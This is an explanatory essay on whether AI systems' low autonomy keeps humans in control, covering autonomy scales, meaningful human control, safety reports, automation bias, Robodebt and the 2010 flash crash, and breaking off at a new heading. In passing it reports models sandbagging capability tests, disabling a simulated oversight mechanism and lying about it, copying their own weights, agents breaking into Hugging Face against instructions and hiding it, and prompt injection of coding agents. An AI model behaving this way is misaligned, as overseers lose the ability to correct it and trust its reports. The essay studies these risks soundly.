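# Does the low autonomy of today's AI keep humans in control, and how long will it last?

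## What do autonomy and control mean for an AI system?

In artificial intelligence, autonomy is the degree to which a system works without people. Human control means that people can direct what a system does, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it in time. A common reassurance about AI is that humans stay in control because AI systems can do little without them. This assumes that autonomy and control are opposite ends of one scale. Testing the claim requires care with the word "autonomy", which researchers use for at least three different things.

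Most of the systems at issue are AI agents. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a developer connects it to tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. Ordinary software around the model passes its output to the tools, feeds the results back and controls when the agent stops to ask a person. A developer can make the agent more or less autonomous by changing this software, without changing the model.

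Suppose a programmer uses the same model in three ways. First, she asks it in a chat window why her program crashes, reads the answer and fixes the code herself. Second, she runs it as a coding agent inside her project, where it proposes edits and commands but carries out each one only after she approves it. Third, she tells the agent one evening to move her company's billing records to a new database, turns off every approval prompt, gives it the passwords and goes home, leaving it to work until morning.

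Real products offer much the same choice. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists use agents to run computing jobs, with three levels called assist, approve and autopilot. Under approve, the default, the agent may edit files inside the user's project but must ask before it writes anywhere else or submits a job. The developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot. The default has changed for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a February survey of deployed agents, recorded that Claude Code asked for approval before it edited files or ran commands. By August, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed "auto mode", which it counts as one of two risky modes, as the built-in default on every subscription plan.

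### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy as ability is how much a system can do without human help. Researchers often measure it by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the system completes. Autonomy as permission is how much people let a system do without their approval. Autonomy as choosing goals, the usual sense in philosophy, is how much a system decides for itself what to pursue.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil describe a company policy that gives each AI system a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it is able to do and an allowed level, from A1 to A5, for what it is permitted to do. Reviewers assess capability first, then set the allowed level no higher than that, based on the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the system's actions, and who answers for them. The team compares this to employment, where someone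 may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature first. They rated one of their own data-engineering agents as highly capable and deliberately held it to a lower allowed level.

The ceiling is a rule for reviewers, though, and nothing in the technology enforces it. A user can grant full permissions to an agent that is bad at its job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a harmless example, an agent that has only a calculator as a tool and runs unsupervised in the background all day. In the paper's terms, this agent has high autonomy but low agency, meaning little capacity to carry out intended actions.

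Choosing goals is more demanding. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes systems to which people have handed some control, such as self-driving cars, from machines that fully govern themselves. A self-driving car picks its lane and speed, but a passenger picks the destination. Wheeler's account of the fuller sense starts with an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who treated autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how far a system's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour emerges from within rather than from an outside design, and how far the system can reflect on its own workings and change them. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent would also form its own life-plan and revise it in light of evidence.

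*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder scale from the computer scientist Bernard Zeigler. At level 1 a system achieves objectives that someone has set, at level 2 it also adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops objectives of its own.

The programmer's three settings differ only in permission. Her model is as capable in the chat window as it is overnight, though in the chat it lacks the tools to use most of its ability. Switching off the prompts doesn't give the model new ends either. The overnight agent will set itself hundreds of small goals, such as installing a library or renaming a column, but all of them serve a task that she chose. However, training might leave a model with aims that nobody intended, and Adewumi and colleagues hold that tests of leading models have already found agents modifying their goals.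 A model could have such aims even in a chat window, where it has no permission to act, but it would have far more opportunity to pursue them during a night of unsupervised work.

### How researchers grade autonomy

The oldest automation scale still in wide use comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. In the version later writers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without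 waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

The chat is at levels 2 to 4 on this scale, depending on whether the programmer asked for options or an answer. Approved edits are level 5 almost by definition. The overnight run is level 7 if the agent writes her a summary for the morning, and level 8 if it only leaves a log that she has to open.

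Two common phrases describe different degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in, but the system doesn't wait for approval. Some classifications add a human off the loop, who learns of an action afterwards, and a human out of the loop, who may never learn of it. The programmer is in the loop when she clicks yes. She would be on the loop if she turned the prompts off and stayed at her desk to watch, and off the loop if she went to sleep and found out later what the system had done.

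The ten levels fit a single decision best, and a night's work contains thousands. Later scales therefore grade the whole working relationship, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation to the scale it adopts for its own risk ratings, which is that of Feng and colleagues. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

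- **L1, operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps when called.
- **L2, collaborator.** Both plan and both work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the work over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
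- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The name "approver" for the user at L4 can mislead, because an L4 agent rarely contacts its user. An agent that needs approval before each action belongs at L1, or at L2 if it also drafts the plan and does its own share of the work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* graded Claude Code anywhere from L1 to L4 depending on the mode, with L4 for running on automatic approval. The overnight agent is then L4 by design, since it could still stop and ask its user a question. While the user is asleep, though, it is hard to see how it differs from an L5 agent.

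Feng and colleagues insist that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Their proposed test doesn't quite fit that claim, because it finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which is close to measuring ability. An evaluator would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help and grade it L5 if it passed some threshold. If it failed, the evaluator would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent passed.

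*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, scoring the code of the software around a model without running it. Two attributes cover impact. One is what actions the system can take, from conversation only up to running arbitrary code. The other is what environment it can reach, from a restricted one up to the open internet and the user's own machine. Three more attributes cover oversight: whether the agent's sequence of steps is fixed, bounded or open-ended; whether it consults a person always, only about when to finish, or never; and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Each attribute gets a low, middle or high score for autonomy, often based on a single setting in the code.

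Three researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Eight scored high on actions, and seven got the score for agents that never consult the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on actions (0.30). The method needs few resources and could cover thousands of programs. It can establish that a prompt exists, but not whether the person answering understands it.

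The table shows grades for the three settings on all of these scales. The grades come from applying the published definitions, and several would change if details of the set-up changed.

| Scale | Chat | Edits with approval of each step | Overnight with full permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 2 to 4 | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Feng and colleagues, L1 to L5 | L1 | L1 or L2 | L4, in effect close to L5 |
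| Cihon and colleagues, impact | Low | High on her own machine | High |
| Cihon and colleagues, oversight | Low | Low to middle | High, apart from the logs |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed level | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
| Zeigler's levels of goal-setting | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The impact row matters most because approving each step does not reduce what the agent could do to the machine. All the protection in the middle column comes from the person giving approval. The capability row is the same in every column because C4, the level at which Zheng and colleagues place advanced coding agents, describes the agent she could build with this model, whatever she allows it to do on a given day.

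Some scales combine the different senses of autonomy, which makes their results confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes one that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. The overnight agent doesn't fit on this scale because it is unsupervised but far from able to do everything. The compendium's statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation is therefore compatible with many agents already working unsupervised.

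### The parts of human control

People control an AI system when they can decide what it should do, notice when it goes wrong, stop it, and correct the result. These four abilities do not all weaken at the same time.

In the chat, the programmer holds all four. She is weakest at noticing mistakes, because a wrong answer can read just like a right one, and Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent that only gives advice can still make people's decisions worse. But the advice changes nothing outside the chat until she acts on it.

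When a user approves an AI system's actions step by step, her control depends more on what she notices. She can direct every move and refuse any of them, but only if she reads and understands what she approves. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

Overnight, she directs the agent only through her first instruction. The agent fills in whatever she left out, so Zheng and colleagues expect failures at this level to come more often from badly specified goals than from mistakes in carrying them out. Her ability to notice problems suffers most. She can still stop the agent, as a user can stop Claude Code at any moment, but that is of little use if she doesn't know something is wrong. Whether she can correct the damage in the morning depends on what the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its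 changes to a version-control system, where a person can roll them back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. Whether she can undo changes to her billing records depends on whether she made a backup.

Permissions can also be hard to revoke. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year and found that once users had let Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, read or delete the files in a folder, they could not take that access back. A related problem is that an agent could change its own permissions by writing to its configuration, so *PegasusAI Studio* requires its agents to always ask before writing outside the project directories.

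None of this means that a person must approve every action to be in control. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which describes a person on the loop. That seems right, but it leaves open what puts someone in that position. Philosophers have a more demanding account of that.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over the use of lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They observe that being in the loop is not enough, because a person whose whole task is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose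 two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have changed its behavior appropriately. An image classifier failed this condition. It told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, until researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. An overnight agent could fail in the same way. It might check that the old and new databases hold the same number of records and report success, even though the programmer and her customers care whether every balance is right.

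The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car at the moment of the crash, and responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Likewise, being asleep during the damage doesn't excuse the programmer if she knew, when she turned off the prompts, what could go wrong.

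A system's level of autonomy doesn't determine whether it meets these conditions. Step-by-step approval can fail the tracing condition if the programmer approves commands she can't read and nobody else involved understands what they will do. The overnight run can in principle meet both conditions if she knows the agent's weaknesses, tries the move on a copy first and has the agent check the balances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that high autonomy and human control can go together. They disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but they did not think the weapons of their day qualified for unsupervised use in unpredictable settings.

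Their notion differs somewhat from the practical one of directing, noticing, stopping and correcting. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes its purpose as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. A system can meet the account's conditions and still do harm if the person behind it wants harm done, and a working off-switch is not enough to meet them. The account also considers how understanding is spread among people. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody is in control, although everyone acts in good faith. The same gap arises if an AI company takes the programmers' place and the woman with the billing records takes the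 commander's.

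## What is the argument that low autonomy keeps humans in control?

People usually give the reassurance in a sentence and leave out the steps. In full, it runs:

1. A system that acts only briefly and on instruction leaves every important decision to people.
2. Whoever makes the important decisions can correct or stop the system.
3. Today's AI systems act only briefly and on instruction.
4. Therefore, people control today's AI systems.

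Premise 3 is the easiest to check and goes out of date the fastest. It describes the programmer's chat window well, but not her overnight run, where the AI still acts on instruction but works for much longer.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as important. A brief action can have large effects, such as a single command that deletes a database. A system that offers her one fix has also passed over others she never saw. A defender could reply that the important decision was still hers, because nothing would have happened if she had refused. That is fair, but being able to refuse protects her only if she can recognise a bad fix.

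This makes premise 2 the weakest. It assumes that anyone who can direct a system can also stop and correct it, and it leaves out the need to notice mistakes. A manager can make every decision about a payroll program and be able to stop it at any time, but still overpay her staff for a year because nobody spots the error and she has no reason to stop it.

### Enough for control, or needed for it?

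If the argument works, it shows that low autonomy is enough to keep humans in control. Many people also take it to mean that control requires low autonomy and will end when autonomy rises. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because something else might keep humans in control when autonomy is high.

Each claim is open to a different kind of counterexample:

| | People have control | People lack control |
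|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Fits both claims | Refutes the guarantee |
| **High autonomy** | Refutes the requirement | Fits both claims |

Autonomy and control are opposite ends of one scale only if low autonomy guarantees human control and human control requires low autonomy. Someone who believes only the first claim should see rising autonomy as removing one reason for confidence, and would still need to ask whether others remain. Someone who believes the second should expect people to lose control as autonomy rises, whatever precautions they take.

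To refute the guarantee, a critic needs an example of a system that does little by itself but still escapes the control of the people in charge of it. One candidate is the "flash crash" of 2010, which Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, blame on trading algorithms that ran without enough oversight. A defender might answer that programs trading without approval were not low in autonomy. Both sides have a point, because the programs had little ability but a lot of permission to act. The test is fair only if people decide beforehand which sense of autonomy they mean and what level counts as low. Otherwise a defender can reclassify every system that escapes control as autonomous, which makes the guarantee true by definition.

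Taken literally, the requirement is already false. The calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe runs unsupervised all day, and nobody has lost control of anything that matters. Its defenders must mean the requirement to apply to systems that can do real damage. If such a system worked alone for a long time without accidents, that would be weak evidence against the requirement, because the system may never have faced a situation in which it would go wrong. Stronger evidence would be a capable agent that went wrong while working alone, but whose users caught it and reversed the damage in time.

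The usual argument that control requires low autonomy is about speed. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a "paradox of autonomy and supervisability", in which highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, so nobody can monitor them in real time. Even when people notice that something is wrong, they often can't see how a model reached its decision. The paper suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions until human supervisors can keep up. This is a good argument against relying on a person to watch and intervene, but it doesn't rule out other means of control, such as limits that people set in advance, automatic alarms or backups. Whittlestone and Clarke more cautiously write that it isn't clear how human oversight would work for systems whose decisions are too fast or too hard to understand, which leaves open that someone might find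 a way.

Both claims also have weaker versions, in which low autonomy makes control easier and high autonomy makes it harder. A single case can't refute these. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, took roughly this view in its preliminary report in July. It said that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as people give them more agency, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The second point is about current methods, so better ones could change it.

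### Unable to act alone, or not allowed to

An AI system might act only briefly and on instruction because it cannot do more or because people do not let it. People who argue that low autonomy keeps humans in control often switch between these explanations without saying so, although the two kinds of limit fail in different ways.

In the inability version, people are in control because the system could not escape correction even if it had every permission. This is the stronger protection while it lasts, since it doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. But it can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up, when a developer trains a better model or connects an existing one to better tools, and the developer may not find out at once. A failed capability test is poor evidence of inability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments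 in which models scored lower than usual on such tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Whether an AI is unable to scheme against its developers also depends on how well people oversee it. Google DeepMind has written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, based on its models' inability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the safety case assumes, without demonstrating it, that AI systems working inside the company will face oversight at least as strong and effective as human employees do. The paper gives several reasons to doubt this. AI systems can produce more output than people can realistically review, and many copies of one model can share the same flaw. People also tend to check less as their trust grows, and companies save money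 by letting them.

If this is right, the inability version can fail even if the model doesn't change, because a system that can't deceive an attentive person may still get past one who has stopped reading. The reviewers add that AI systems may come to write the code for the monitors and logs used to oversee them, so the oversight would no longer be independent. This worry is realistic, since the UN panel cites a report that AI generates 75% of AI developers' new code.

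In the permission version, the system might be able to do a great deal alone, but people keep the decisions for themselves. Whittlestone and Clarke consider a simple form of this argument, that people could avoid serious accidents by having a human approve or make every final decision. They doubted that this would last, because they expected commercial pressure to deploy more autonomous systems. Claude Code's default changed from asking before each edit to running in auto mode, a small example of how people can stop being asked for permission. Whittlestone and Clarke also find it plausible that people could hand over decisions gradually and realise what they had lost only when society depended on the systems almost entirely.

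Requiring permission can fail to keep humans in control even while the rules stay in place. The person who approves each step may stop paying attention, or an outsider may take over the agent and use whatever permissions it has. The UN panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documentation or code that widely used coding agents read. The attackers got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

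The most serious problem is that the system may not obey the limit. According to the panel, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and cases in which they don't are accumulating. A rule that an agent must ask first is therefore only as reliable as whatever makes the agent obey it. That could be a technical barrier the agent can't get past, but then the permission version also depends on inability. It could instead be that the agent has no tendency to break the rule, which depends on how its training turned out. This hardly matters for weak systems, because almost any barrier will stop them. As systems get better at finding ways around barriers, permission by itself protects less.

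One advantage of limiting AI by permission is that people can often take the permission back. A company that has given its agents too much freedom can restore the approval prompts tomorrow, if it still has the access and the will. A limit that comes from an AI's inability is harder to restore once the AI gains the ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. People who propose building AI only as a tool are trying to make a limit on autonomy last by choosing it deliberately.

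### The argument that people decide what AI does

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark asked what would happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks, and compared the development of AI to an asteroid heading for Earth. One critic, writing from a social science perspective, replied that humans, not AI, decide what tasks AI performs. The critic argued that machines have no values, that people set their objectives, and that more intelligence does not give a machine a motive of its own. Machines also run on energy, materials and code that people supply, and they have an off switch. On this view, a machine could act against its program only if it were in effect alive, which would require physical independence, self-programming, a survival instinct and the ability to reproduce.

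This argument is mostly about autonomy in the sense of choosing goals, although it sounds like the argument from low autonomy. The critic accepts that machines may have a great deal of autonomy in the other senses, and discusses weapons that select and attack targets without a person making the final decision. The critic holds that even with these weapons, humans still control the outcome and are responsible for it, because they built the machinery and defined the targets.

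An AI can pursue aims that nobody gave it, even if it is not alive and has no values in the critic's sense. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, which nobody had told it to do. A much more capable system with a similar fault could cause a lot of trouble without having a survival instinct.

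The off switch is a stronger argument, and it is a form of the inability version. An AI system can't run without electricity and hardware that people maintain. But to escape its developer's control, it needs only a server that somebody else keeps running. Tests are needed to find out how close models are to doing this. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get access to cloud computing.

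The critic also admits that an autonomous weapon can get out of control and kill people unintentionally, just as a high-speed train or a car can. The critic concludes that humans have made a mistake and should get control back. This is a reasonable view about responsibility, and it fits the drunk-driving case behind the tracing condition. But if people can lose control of a train, which has no goals, then a lack of goals doesn't guarantee that they stay in control.

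Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) also emphasize the people behind the machine. They are responding to an incident this summer, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident in September. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the breach was a failure of corporate oversight, and that the brief makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery by treating the breach mainly as a fault in the model. The panel partly agrees. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Holding OpenAI liable would give it a strong reason to keep its agents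 contained, but it might not know how to contain much more capable ones.

### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

The most authoritative statement of the inability version is in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It says, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but adds that they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

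The definition is strict enough to exclude an agent that deletes a company's records against orders, if someone can then switch the agent off. The chapter covers only what the report calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control through their own behaviour. It does not cover passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they stop exercising control. Low ability offers less protection here, since people can depend too much on a system that only gives advice.

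Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. The arguments above correspond closely to these three factors. According to the inability version, systems lack the capabilities. The permission version relies on keeping the environment restrictive, and Tegmark's critic denies the propensity. The report's reassurance in February was based on systems lacking the capabilities. Bengio and colleagues said that existing systems sometimes behaved in ways nobody intended, and they expected economic pressure to weaken limits on permissions and access.

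Their evidence on capabilities was mixed:

- **Undermining oversight.** When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards. Leading models had also begun to recognise when they were being tested.
- **Working alone for long.** Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. On longer tasks they lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.
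- **Persisting against shutdown.** Models had shown parts of this ability in some laboratory settings, but they could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves.

A system would have to combine such abilities over a long period in the real world, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this. Low autonomy was therefore a large part of their case, but not all of it. They also reported that experts disagreed deeply about the future. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

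The report used evidence published before December 2025, so it judged systems at least five months older than those in the incidents of May to July 2026. No updated edition appears to have been published since. But its chair, Bengio, soon began to stress the other half of the sentence. At a session on the report on 20 February, he named the rise of agents that run for long periods with access to passwords and the internet as a key emerging risk, according to a summary by dig.watch (2026), *AI Safety at the Global Level*.

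Bengio went further after the incidents. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) calls them a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In the UN panel's press release of 21 September, Bengio, its co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are almost exactly the three factors from the February report. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he stressed that the agents had acted against instructions, which counts especially against the permission version of the argument.

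The panel's brief uses a broader definition of loss of control than the February judgement did, so it does not simply reverse that judgement. In the brief, loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Regaining control need not be costly or impossible, so a temporary failure could count. People did stop the activity at OpenAI, and no loss of control took place by February's stricter definition, so the February judgement may still be true. But some of the evidence behind it is out of date, because agents have now evaded restrictions on real company systems and tried to hide what they did. The panel's page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and the panel warns against treating that uncertainty as evidence that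 AI systems will stay controllable.

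## Can people lose control of systems that have little autonomy?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face this summer had a great deal of autonomy, so the incident can't show whether low autonomy is enough to keep people in control. Answering that question requires cases in which a system did little by itself. Some such systems, like a program that advises radiologists, aren't allowed to act at all. Others, like the trading program that helped set off the stock market crash of 2010, can do only one simple thing but do it without anyone's approval.

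### Accepting wrong advice

A doctor who makes the final decision after a program suggests a diagnosis may not be in full control, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later documented it in medicine. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate of it comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

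In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested grade, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and they were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look worse than it was.

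The study's design exaggerates the danger in some ways. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The radiologists in the study also never read images without the AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to grade anyway.

In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read every scan once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% of the time when they saw the false alarm.

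| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms had no measurable effect on the most experienced readers. This is encouraging, but each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings. False alarms may also be easier to resist because they point to a spot that an expert can examine and dismiss, while a false all-clear gives the expert nothing to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which false all-clears cut the median share of cancers that readers found from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed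 that readers fixated less often and for less time when the AI had wrongly cleared a case.

So a program with no power to act can still change what a person looks at. In all three studies, the AI only made suggestions and a radiologist made every decision. The radiologists could always direct and stop the system, but they did not reliably notice its mistakes. These results count against the permission version of the argument, on which people stay in control because they keep the decisions for themselves. The problem may still have a remedy, such as having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's.

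### Robodebt

Automation bias affects people who check a machine's output, but Australia's Robodebt scheme largely did away with the checking. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a program to identify people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. According to Information Age, the program divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If this estimate didn't match the income the person had reported, the program automatically raised a debt.

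Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and goes on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The program spreads her wages evenly over all 26 fortnights of the year and records A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It therefore flags her as having underreported her income and calculates that she owes some of her benefits back.

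The Robodebt program had very little autonomy in the sense of ability. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the program could only apply fixed rules to the data it received, and called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. However, the government gave it a lot of permission, letting it take over work that people used to do. In one phase of the scheme, the commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub, 2023).

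The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2023).

Ministers and officials had decided to run the scheme, but in that phase nobody decided whether a particular person owed money. The officials could have switched the program off on any day. Many people noticed that it was wrong, including recipients, who found their debts hard to dispute because the letters didn't explain how the program had calculated them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme went on. The commission also heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme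 might be illegal. Control failed at the correction stage, because the people who could act on the warnings didn't do so until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled against the scheme.

Most of the remedies in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) would not make a program like this less autonomous. The commission wanted the government to give people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, explain in plain language how they work, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decision-making.

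### The crash of 6 May 2010

Traders had only minutes to respond to the flash crash, whereas Australian officials had more than four years to stop Robodebt. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010), before it recovered most of the loss.

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the two US regulators responsible, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The extracts reprinted by TraderPlanet begin with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m. the company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of trading volume. The program took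 no account of price or time, according to MarketWatch's summary of the report, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Tying sales to volume usually stops a big seller from swamping a quiet market. But volume counts how often contracts change hands, so it can rise without any new buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first absorbed the selling and then began passing the contracts among themselves. If each contract changed hands twice instead of once, volume doubled and so did the program's rate of selling, even though the market had no more real buyers than before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report as saying that in the worst seconds, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200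 more. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

The panic spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% above or below the securities' value moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000.

A person at the fund company chose the program and started it. The choice may not have taken much thought, since investors pick an algorithm with a few clicks on a drop-down menu, according to CFTC material on automated trading. After that, people failed to notice the problem and stop it in time. The trouble came from how the programs interacted. Neither the fund company's program nor anyone using it had failed in an obvious way, so someone who inspected the programs one at a time might have approved them all. Another simple machine, an automatic safeguard at the exchange,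 ended the worst of it by pausing futures trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

The selling program's share of the blame for the crash is debatable. FOW also reported the seller's defence that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already made the markets nervous and buyers scarce. That makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on low autonomy to keep humans in control, since a crude program can set off a crisis in an already unstable environment.

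Both this program and Robodebt were permitted to do a lot, so a case in which people still made the decision would test the guarantee more strictly.

### The strike on the school in Minab

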